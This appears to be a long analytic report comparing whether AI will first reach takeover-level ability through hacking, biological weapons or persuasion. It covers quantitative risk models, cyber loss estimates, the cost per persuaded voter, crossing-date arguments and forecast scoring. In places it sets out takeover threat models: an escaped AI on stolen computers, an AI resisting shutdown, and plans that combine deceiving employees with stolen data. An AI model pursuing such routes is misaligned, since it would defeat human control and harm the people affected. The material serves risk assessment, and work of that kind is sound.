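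Ranking the routes by expected harm does not show which will succeed first. With AI, the fraud succeeds about 300 times a year, while the pathogen attack succeeds about once in 250 years and kills 10,000 people when it does. The route with the greater expected harm may therefore be the one that takes longer to succeed.

### From risk thresholds to risk models

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that AI companies set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, as other industries do. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do. If they set these limits separately for each field, they may accept much more risk in one than in another without noticing. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that a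 company could measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and apply the same limit to both.

They did not think risk estimates were reliable enough to settle whether to release a model. They recommended using risk limits mainly to help choose capability limits, which are easier to test.

In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for producing such estimates:

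1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the factors of the formula, and the chance of success into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
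6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

The fifth step is meant to convert a test score into an estimate of harm. Experts might have to estimate how likely a criminal gang is to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task is the hardest its AI can do. They answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. The conversion is therefore a judgement that other people can inspect and dispute.

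As a small check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. The check involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that someone who knows real attacks can recognise a false probability.

Murray and colleagues intended the method for manipulation, biological weapons and loss of control as well, but had tested it mainly on cyber. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a companion paper by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), applied it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by states. The AI of autumn 2025 raised expected annual losses in seven of the nine. The estimates fell for the other two, espionage and the use of ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until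 the victim pays) against large companies. The fall may be partly an artefact, since the estimates with AI often had narrower ranges than those without it.

Most of these figures came from language models simulating experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 human specialists, and the nine who accepted worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. In that scenario, the humans' estimates of how much AI multiplied the risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The two groups roughly agreed about probabilities but not about quantities such as the number of attackers. The researchers called their results illustrative and advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

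### A cyber estimate of $68 billion

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) is the most direct attempt to put several fields on this scale. Anterola, Ball and colleagues wanted to translate the companies' differently worded limits into expected harm so that outsiders could compare them. They estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to global cybercrime losses.

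They began with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divided this among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assumed how many extra attempts AI would bring and how many of those would succeed. For password phishing, they started from 80 million attempts a year and $10,000 of harm per success. They then assumed that AI would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones would work:

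80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The table groups their ten results into seven:

| Kind of attack | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Password phishing and account takeover | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud and similar deception | $15.0 billion |
| Simple malware | $7.2 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at larger firms | $18.0 billion |
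| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole nation | $0.01 billion |

All these results scale with the $500 billion baseline, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total could therefore range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, even with the other assumptions held fixed. The baseline includes spending on defence but leaves out costs such as stolen intellectual property.

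Only the $18.0 billion for larger firms depends directly on a test of AI. It assumes a 60% success rate, which Anterola and colleagues took from Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, a simulated network without defenders. When they multiplied the chances of completing each step of an attack on a larger firm, they got 8.4%, about a seventh of the rate they used, and they did not resolve the discrepancy. The other $49.9 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total, comes from assumptions about AI's effect on other attacks, mostly simple ones.

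Other simplifications raise or lower the total. The calculation applies AI's success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attempts on the first five rows succeeded at the same rates, the total would be about $164 billion. It also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

Access matters even more. Anterola and colleagues assumed that releasing the model for anyone to download would double the harm, to $135.8 billion, while restricting it to vetted customers would cut it to $0.32 billion. These multipliers, like the extra attempts and success rates, are assumptions, not measurements. The researchers draw a firm conclusion only about public access, which would add more than $1 billion a year even with the lowest baseline.

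### No figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biology but do not put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their historical frequency is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths would be hypothetical. Experts can refine one another's guesses, but they have no series of past attacks to check them against, whereas cyber analysts can use crime records to correct a bad estimate.

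The researchers divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of completing each. AI already helps a great deal with planning, but the physical work limits the overall chance of success. Suppose AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 50% to 100%, while the chance of completing everything else stays at 1 in 1,000. The overall chance doubles, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, but better planning can't raise it any further. Any further increase would have to come from the later stages, which laboratory automation and AI design tools may already be making easier. Some stages can also be completed in more than one way, so treating each as a single obstacle makes the whole attack look harder than it is.

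Anthropic's trials with experts provide the closest evidence on a whole attack. People scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but the company judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and the scores measure the quality of written protocols, not the chance that an attack would succeed.

Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future limit that could apply, for example, when AI doubles the chance of success, provided that the gain comes from the difficult physical stages. They acknowledge that nobody can apply such a limit yet, because the estimates for those stages don't exist. The common scale can therefore include biology in principle, but nobody can yet assign it a value.

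### Dollars and deaths

Even with a figure for biological harm, someone would still have to compare it with the cyber figure. Anterola and colleagues count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. They connect the two through SB 53, a California law under which a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

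Dividing one limit by the other gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. But the limits only mark when each outcome is bad enough to count under the law, so they don't show that the two are equally bad. The law also counts a serious injury the same as a death. And it applies to single incidents, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total, made up mostly of small crimes far below the limit.

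Economists convert deaths into dollars more explicitly, using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Governments use such figures in decisions such as whether a safer road is worth its cost. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths would equal $500 million, half of SB 53's financial limit. Anterola and colleagues mention this method but prefer to count casualties, which avoids putting a disputed price on each life.

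Converting deaths to dollars works best for small risks spread over many people. At $10 million per death, the deaths of all eight billion people would total $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so the figure doesn't measure what people would give up to avoid the loss. A conversion that helps compare fraud with a small outbreak may therefore be meaningless for the worst outcomes.

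### Adding persuasion

Anterola and colleagues cover cyber, biology and the automation of AI research, the three areas that the main AI companies track, and leave persuasion out. The formula can be tried on three very different uses of persuasion:

| Factor | Fraud | Swinging an election | Recruiting an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Known only in part | No overall count | Unknown |
| Chance of success | Some records, mostly of successes | Survey experiments, with effects that fade | Untested with real stakes |
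| Harm per success | Money lost | No agreed unit | Depends on what the insider does |

Counting persuasion attempts requires deciding whether an attempt is a message, a conversation or a whole campaign, which might contain half a million conversations. The baseline is also enormous, because people have always tried to persuade one another through advertising, politics and ordinary talk.

The chance of success has the best data, but "success" has to mean the act that does the harm. A petition experiment measures how likely people are to sign, which would be enough to estimate expected harm only if signing were the harmful act.

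Harm per success is the hardest factor to estimate. A fraud victim loses a sum of money, but a changed vote has no agreed price, and people who support the winner may consider it a benefit. The harm per vote also varies. In an election decided by 10,000 votes, extra votes for the loser change the government only if there are more than 10,000 of them. Multiplying the number of persuaded voters by an average harm would miss that threshold. Manipulation, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, can also occur without financial loss, so an analyst would have to decide whether it is a harm in itself and how to price it.

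*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) applied a similar formula to AI that persuades the people responsible for controlling it. However, the researchers found the impact hard to quantify, and their eight experts disagreed about which scenarios were riskiest. The analysis also left out the mass public.

The cyber estimate already includes some persuasion. Phishing and business email fraud work largely by deceiving people, and they account for $34.2 billion of the $67.9 billion. They are commonly classified as cyber. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses AI-aided phishing as its case study of a cyber risk. If an analyst moved those two rows to persuasion, cyber would fall to $33.7 billion and persuasion would be slightly ahead. The ranking of the two fields on this scale therefore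 depends on how the analyst classifies these frauds.

### The cost of a result

Comparing costs might avoid having to value harm, since an analyst can estimate what an attacker pays for a result without deciding how bad the result is. For persuasion, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that changing one American voter's position on a policy costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with video advertising.

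In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots using Claude models from late 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as human videos. In the first experiment, each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks.

The researchers then paid for real advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the AI. If each conversation has a 5% chance of producing a lasting change, the cost per persuaded voter is $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this cost to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site lowered it to $48.

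For video, Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement costs 5 cents per viewing and has only 1% of the effect it had in the survey, because people pay less attention outside a study. This reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05 percentage points, so the cost per person persuaded is $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100. For the chatbot, they assumed that the full survey effect would carry over, which they acknowledged might overstate the chatbot's power.

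The choice of 1% determines whether video or chatbot conversations look cheaper. It was the lowest estimate from the 12 specialists consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly a tenth as much as the unpaid chatbot conversations. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI makes persuasion cheaper, though newer models may persuade better than the ones in the study.

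Even at a low price, an attacker can persuade only a limited number of voters. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement with the $1 offer to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters, and they thought even these figures might be too high.

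Hacking also has a cost per result. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, at a median cost of $168. That buys control of a small simulated network, while the $74 buys a changed opinion, so the lower figure doesn't make persuasion the better bargain. In biology, researchers can price a laboratory trial, but they have no comparable price for a successful attack.

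Comparing capabilities by cost per result is fair when the result is the same. An AI could get a company's password by breaking into the system or by deceiving an employee, and an analyst could compare the full cost of each method, including failed attempts. This would work for some small steps towards a takeover, but seldom for biology, because using a pathogen rarely achieves the same result as stealing a password.

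An AI may be limited by something other than money. An escaped AI running on stolen computers, for example, might pay nothing for computing but have very little time before someone notices it. Murray and colleagues considered basing their models on cost but chose probability, partly because cost combines money, time and knowledge, and analysts must then convert between them.

### Many small losses and one takeover

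The main objection to using the estimates so far for ordering claims is that they describe harm by human criminals, most of it in many small losses, whereas a takeover would be a single extreme event with an AI as the attacker. In the cyber estimate, attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole nation are the closest to a takeover, and they contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion, or one dollar in 7,000. Halving the amount of phishing would greatly reduce the total but have almost no bearing on whether an AI could seize power.

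The other factors change as well. The number of attempts by criminals depends on how many criminals there are and whether a company lets them use its model. An AI acting for itself needs no customer account, so restricting access to vetted customers might prevent most of the crime but do little to stop a takeover. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no non-AI baseline. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling those separately. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), some researchers argue that traditional probabilistic methods cannot deal with loss of control at all, because it arises from interactions within a complex system rather than from the failure of one part.

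The best reply is that the objection applies to the scenarios people have modelled so far, not to the method. The formula doesn't require many small events. Analysts can also avoid reducing everything to one average. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Kaplan and Garrick's classic 1981 approach, which defines risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly models the number of catastrophic AI events separately from the loss in each. Koessler and colleagues explain that regulators in other industries often plot how frequently accidents kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people. A rare disaster stays visible on such a chart however much petty crime there is.

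An analyst could therefore write one takeover scenario for each route. All three scenarios would end in roughly the same outcome, so the harm would cancel out of the comparison, and the common unit would be the probability of a takeover within a stated period. The analyst would not need to convert deaths into dollars or decide what a vote is worth. If the chance of a takeover in a given year were 0.2% through hacking and 0.1% through persuasion, hacking would carry twice the expected harm, whatever value anyone put on a takeover.

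Those probabilities are hard to estimate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades scenarios by how severe and lasting the loss of control would be, but does not estimate how likely any of them is. A panel of experts could supply numbers by following the six steps. But they would have no record of past AI takeovers to draw on, whereas the cybersecurity reviewer who spotted three false probabilities had years of recorded attacks.

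## Whether an order can be claimed without a common scale

Risk levels, percentiles, task lengths and expected harm have all failed to put persuasion, hacking and biology on one scale that reaches as far as a takeover. A sceptic could conclude that nobody has grounds for saying which takeover threshold AI will cross first. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. Tests of persuasion, hacking and biology give results that share no unit.
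2. Putting things in order requires a shared unit.
3. Therefore, the results support no claim about the order in which AI will cross the three thresholds.

The first premise is true, but the second is false, because incommensurable things can still be comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square's side and diagonal, for which the Greeks had no common unit even though the diagonal was plainly longer.

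An ordering claim is about dates, which already share a unit, so it doesn't need a common scale for capabilities. The sceptic is right, though, that nobody can rank the routes by comparing today's scores directly.

### Crossing dates

According to the encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, scientists are mainly interested in findings that stay the same when the scale changes. Crossing dates have this property.

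Write *P*(*t*) for the AI's position on date *t* and *T* for the takeover threshold, both in the units of the same capability measure. The crossing date is the earliest *t* at which

*P*(*t*) ≥ *T*

Now relabel the measure by replacing every value *x* with *f*(*x*), where *f* can be any function that gives a higher output for a higher input. The threshold becomes *f*(*T*) and the position becomes *f*(*P*(*t*)). Because *f* preserves order,

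*f*(*P*(*t*)) ≥ *f*(*T*) exactly when *P*(*t*) ≥ *T*

The AI therefore first reaches the threshold on the same date as before. This holds even if we relabel the hacking scores with one function and the biology scores with a completely different one, so the order of the two dates can't change.

The invented figures below are readings from the start of each year. The second row replaces hours with their base-10 logarithms, and the fourth replaces percentages with ranks.

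| Measure | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Threshold | First reading at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon, hours | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 100 | 2029 |
| The same, as logarithms | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2029 |
| Novices who finish laboratory work | 5% | 8% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 2030 |
| The same, as ranks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2030 |

Hacking comes first whichever rows we use. Comparing the scores directly is much less stable, because the result depends on the units. In 2029, the hacking horizon of 160 hours is higher than the laboratory figure of 15, but in working years of 2,000 hours it becomes 0.08, which is lower.

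A forecaster in early 2028 would have only the first two columns, and here the choice of scale does matter. A straight line through 10 and 40 hours reaches the threshold at the start of 2030, while one through their logarithms reaches it around the beginning of September 2028. The true crossing date is the same on both scales, but to predict it the forecaster has to know which scale progress is steady on. There are at least several years of hacking results to check this against, but only one large trial for laboratory work.

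### A stronger sceptical argument

A more careful sceptic would accept that dates are comparable and deny that we have any:

1. To date a crossing from test results, one must know the takeover threshold in the units of the test.
2. Nobody has set a takeover threshold in the units of any existing test.
3. The tests may not track the abilities that a takeover would require.
4. Therefore, the test results give no crossing dates, and so no order.

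The second premise is hard to dispute. Karnofsky came close to setting thresholds for all three fields with his "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger strong safeguards. His basic tripwire in biology is an AI that can advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise as well as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. One of his cyber tripwires is an AI that raises a moderately resourced state's technical operations to the level of the top intelligence services. His persuasion tripwire is an AI that greatly increases the number of people persuaded per dollar.

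None of these is stated in points, hours or completed tasks on an existing test, and they describe possible catastrophes rather than takeovers. Karnofsky criticised AI companies' thresholds for leaving too much open to interpretation. His own are more specific, and he gave illustrative figures for some, but he called the whole set a sketch.

Evidence also supports the third premise. A cyber range test ends before the network's owners try to take it back, signing a petition is a small request, and laboratory trials have tested novices more thoroughly than experts. But the second and third premises don't weaken the case for an order equally. An unknown threshold may matter little if the ability is growing exponentially.

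### The cost of an unknown threshold

Suppose that a takeover by hacking would require a time horizon somewhere between a working week of 40 hours and a working year of 2,000. The threshold is then uncertain by a factor of 50. Using the earlier formula for a horizon that keeps doubling, we can subtract the earliest crossing date from the latest:

spread = doubling time × log₂(*T*high / *P*) − doubling time × log₂(*T*low / *P*)

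= doubling time × log₂(*T*high / *T*low)

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the spread is 4.7 × log₂(50), or about 27 months.

The time between reaching the two thresholds does not depend on the present position *P*, so it can be calculated even though the newest models are beyond what AISI's task suite can measure. An AI with a horizon of 10 hours would reach 40 hours in about 9 months and 2,000 hours in about 36. If it started at 20 hours, it would reach each threshold 4.7 months sooner, and the two dates would still be 27 months apart.

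Each further doubling of the uncertainty widens the range of dates by only 4.7 months. Even if the threshold were uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the range would be less than four years. So someone who has almost no idea how much hacking ability a takeover requires could still have a useful range of dates.

The result depends on the doubling time. AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives a spread of 23 to 28 months, and its earlier estimate of eight months gives a spread of 45 months. AISI also warned that its exponential curve is an imperfect model and not a prediction. If the horizon instead grew by a fixed 100 hours a year, the same uncertainty about the threshold would spread the dates over nearly 20 years.

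The range of dates also assumes, more basically, that some horizon between 40 and 2,000 hours would be enough for a takeover. If taking over requires an ability that the suite doesn't test, such as keeping control of computers while their owners try to shut them down, the AI could pass 2,000 hours without being able to take over. The range would then have no reliable upper end. The third premise, about what the tests track, is therefore a more serious problem than the missing thresholds.

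### Why persuasion has no such calculation

For persuasion, even the first steps of this calculation are missing. Opinion change can't keep doubling because the scale stops at 100 points, so an effect of 12 points could double only three times, to 96. Researchers also haven't run one fixed test on several generations of models for long enough to establish a trend. They have used different issues, participants and comparison groups, so a graph combining their results would mix changes in AI with changes in the experiments.

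A trend in opinion change might also be a poor guide to what people do. In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on support for the petitions varied more than tenfold between persuasion strategies, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, while the effect on signatures varied by a factor of less than 1.5. A tenfold improvement in changing opinions could therefore come with almost no improvement in getting signatures. Signatures can't simply replace opinion change as the measure, because participants were paid to give the AI their attention, which an AI outside a study would first have to get.

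Karnofsky's proposed measure, people persuaded per dollar, is more promising because it has no fixed ceiling. If researchers repeated Chen and colleagues' cost estimates with every new generation of models, they could estimate how fast the measure doubles. They would still need a threshold range, and it is not obvious that one exists. Even if persuasion were free, its audience would be limited, and an AI that could change votes cheaply might still be unable to make an army obey it.

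Persuasion may also have a natural limit below the takeover threshold, in which case AI would never reach that threshold. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argued that any such limit is unlikely to lie exactly at the level of the most charismatic humans. The fastest runner in history is at the far end of a bell curve, and how far out that end lies depends on how many people have lived, not on a physical limit on speed. Similarly, it would be a coincidence if the most persuasive person had reached the limit of persuasion. This is a good argument that AI can surpass the best human persuaders, but it gives no reason to think that the limit is high enough for a takeover, because listeners may have reasons to refuse that no amount of charm can overcome.

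### Ranges that overlap

The order of two routes is clear even without exact dates if the latest plausible date for one is earlier than the earliest plausible date for the other. If the ranges overlap, the order can only be given as a probability.

For example, suppose AI will cross the hacking threshold within the 27 months from January 2028, and the biology threshold within the five years from July 2029. Suppose also that every date within each range is equally likely, and that the two dates are independent. The ranges overlap for nine months. The chance that both dates fall in the overlap is 9/27 × 9/60, or 5%. Biology comes first in half of those cases and never otherwise, so hacking comes first with a probability of 97.5%. These ranges are invented, but they show that we can be confident about the order while being quite unsure of the dates.

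Real crossing dates would not be independent, because some causes would move all of them. Karnofsky's most general tripwire is AI that can do the work of top AI researchers. He thought it might lead to AI that becomes vastly better at weapons development, hacking and persuasion, with little time to respond. Such an acceleration would make every date harder to predict, but it need not change the order. If hacking requires less overall AI progress than biology does, AI will cross the hacking threshold first, however fast it progresses.

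Faster AI research could put biology further behind persuasion and cyber, because some biological work, such as growing cells, would not speed up with it. The acceleration could also make the order less useful. If everything moved ten times as fast, a gap of 14 months between two thresholds would shrink to about six weeks, leaving governments little time after the first crossing to prepare for the second.

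Evidence about rates can also move one range relative to another when nobody knows the thresholds. CSIS argued in 2026 that cyber threats were being realised faster than those in other fields. Hackers can do all their work online, and developers can more easily train skills whose results they can check, such as coding. These are reasons to expect hacking ability to grow rapidly and to move the cyber range earlier, but they don't show how much ability is needed to reach the threshold. Someone could accept everything CSIS wrote about rates and still expect the biological route to come first if they thought that one successful pathogen would bring down every organised opponent, while computer networks can always be switched off and rebuilt.

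### When one plan contains another

Some ordering claims need no measurements at all. If plan B requires everything that plan A requires and something else besides, then B can't become possible before A. Write *t*A for the date when A becomes possible and *t*extra for the date when AI can meet the additional requirement. Then

*t*B = max(*t*A, *t*extra) ≥ *t*A

A plan to recruit someone for illegal laboratory work and then guide them through making a pathogen includes the recruiting as a step. AI therefore can't become able to carry out the whole plan before it can do the recruiting, although it could become able to do both at the same time if the guidance turned out to be the easier part.

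This is the most secure kind of ordering claim, but it doesn't rank the three routes. Recruiting one helper takes far less persuasion than winning control of a country, so the pathogen plan contains only a small piece of the persuasion route. An AI with access to a robotic laboratory might not need a helper. Similarly, taking over a data centre by hacking requires the ability to break into it, but not the ability to design a virus. Ranking the routes as wholes requires estimating dates.

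### How forecasts across the fields have fared

Forecasters already compare the fields in dates and probabilities, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, described a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Among other things, it asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level in each category of its original Preparedness Framework by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the answers of the 421 participants and the outcomes:

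| Category | Change in level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Category removed |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The median forecast scores 0.16 for cyber, 0.49 for CBRN and about 0.12 for autonomy. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, but these scores give little reason for confidence about the next threshold.

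The biggest error concerned biology. Epoch AI reports that many participants doubted that models could invent truly new threats, and they seem to have been right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and participants underestimated that possibility. The biosecurity forecasters who predicted the Active Site trial made the opposite mistake, expecting far too many novices to succeed. The first group was predicting a company's risk rating and the second a laboratory result, and AI's biology capability looked more advanced in the rating than in the laboratory.

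Even the "yes" for CBRN involved a judgement. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved, because OpenAI's revised framework tracked biology and chemistry differently. Epoch AI later decided that the models had met the original definition. It could not make a similar decision for persuasion, because OpenAI had stopped rating it. Participants had thought persuasion's rating was more likely to rise than CBRN's, but that forecast can't be checked.

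Survey participants also predicted that the best result on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, would rise from 35% to 62% by the end of 2025. It reached 82%. Part of the error came from a starting point that was too low. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government evaluation had already put OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If participants had added the same 27 points to that figure, they would have predicted 72%, which is still too low. Epoch AI suggests that some participants ignored the existing trend, and that others expected companies to hide high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

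The organisers recruited participants mainly through X and a newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The participants underestimated dangerous capabilities in cyber and biology, although one might expect people with these views to overestimate them.

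The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an AI of late 2025 that was a good hacker and could offer terrorists substantial help with bioweapons. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the scenario's own publisher, AI Futures Project, judged that AI's help to human hackers was very strong, but that it was unclear how well AI could hack by itself. It considered bioweapon capabilities on track, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their models' biological risk levels. The scenario gave both abilities to the same model at the same time, so its success here is not evidence that one comes before the other.

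AI Futures Project estimated that, across its numerical predictions, progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events that the scenario placed 12 months apart would be about 18 months apart. A slowdown is certain to preserve the order of events only if it affects every field equally, and this one did not. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, while scores on a standard programming test were well behind it. The average pace therefore doesn't establish that the order of hacking, biology and persuasion will hold.

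None of these forecasts was about takeover. The survey covered a company's ratings and a hacking benchmark, and forecasters could learn the answers within about a year. They would get no such feedback on a takeover threshold, because the crossing may go unnoticed until an AI attempts a takeover. Forecasters can use probabilities to compare unlike fields, but those probabilities are only as reliable as the reasoning and track record behind them.

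### If a takeover combines routes

An ordering claim treats the three routes as separate, but an AI could use all of its abilities at once. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* makes a strong case that an AI would have to do so to cause human extinction. Its author, Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine how an AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change.

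Vermeer's team considered pathogens a plausible way to cause human extinction, but not an easy one. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them in other ways. The team concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going without human support. On this view, an AI with superb biological knowledge but no ability to persuade is not ahead on the biological route, because it can't complete that route.

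Takeover is less demanding than extinction. An AI that kept people working for it would not need to survive without them, for example. But the point about combining abilities still applies, and it can make the order of the separate thresholds irrelevant. In this invented example, each plan becomes possible when AI reaches the last level of ability it requires:

| Plan | Enough hacking | Enough persuasion | Plan possible |
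|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking alone | 2032 | Not needed | 2032 |
| Persuasion alone | Not needed | 2034 | 2034 |
| Both together | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 |

The combined plan needs less of each ability, because the AI can trick an employee into giving it a password that it could not steal, and use stolen messages to make the trick convincing. In this example, AI crosses the hacking threshold before the persuasion threshold, but the combined plan makes a takeover possible in 2030, two years before either route would work alone. A plan becomes possible on the date its last requirement is met, and the takeover date is the earliest such date among all plans.

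The word "first" can still have a clear meaning. It could refer to the ability that would be sufficient by itself soonest if the others stayed at their present level, or to the missing ability that is preventing the easiest combined plan. In the example, hacking comes first in the former sense and persuasion in the latter, even though both answers use the same dates. People who disagree about whether hacking or persuasion "comes first" may be answering different questions.

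Persuasion might also matter mainly because it speeds up the rest. Alexander weakly predicted that superhuman persuasion is possible, and noted that AIs could use it before automating the economy, including to win support for automating it. But he thought the *AI 2027* scenario would end much the same way without it. If he is right, persuasion could be the first of the three to become useful to an AI seeking power, but never be a route to takeover by itself.

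### Thresholds that depend on defences

Better defences can also raise the takeover thresholds. Karnofsky said that "No AI risk is only about AI". He expected, for example, that if AI made fraud much easier, early incidents would lead banks to invest in detecting it, possibly with the same kind of AI.

The fields differ in how quickly defenders can respond. CSIS describes a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown weaknesses in real software and produced 11 patches. A patch can reach many computers within days. In biology, an updated US framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA was due in August 2025, and CSIS reported a year later that it was still unfinished. This difference in response time might make the biological threshold arrive earlier relative to the cyber one, even if AI's hacking ability is growing faster.

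A forecast of the order can change the order. Suppose AI is forecast, on present plans, to cross the cyber threshold in three years and the biological one in four. Governments respond by spending heavily on computer security, which delays the cyber crossing by two years, so AI crosses the biological threshold first. The forecast order did not occur, but it might have if nobody had acted on the forecast.

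There can still be a fact about which route comes first, as long as the claim specifies how defences will develop. Engineers can sensibly estimate which of two bridges will fail first if the owners keep to their maintenance schedules, even though a repair would change the answer. Similarly, "hacking before biology if defences develop as currently planned" is a definite claim, and it can be true even if governments then change their plans. But forecasters would have to record which defences they assumed. Otherwise, nobody could tell later whether a forecast failed because the forecasters misjudged the AI or because the forecast prompted people to protect themselves.
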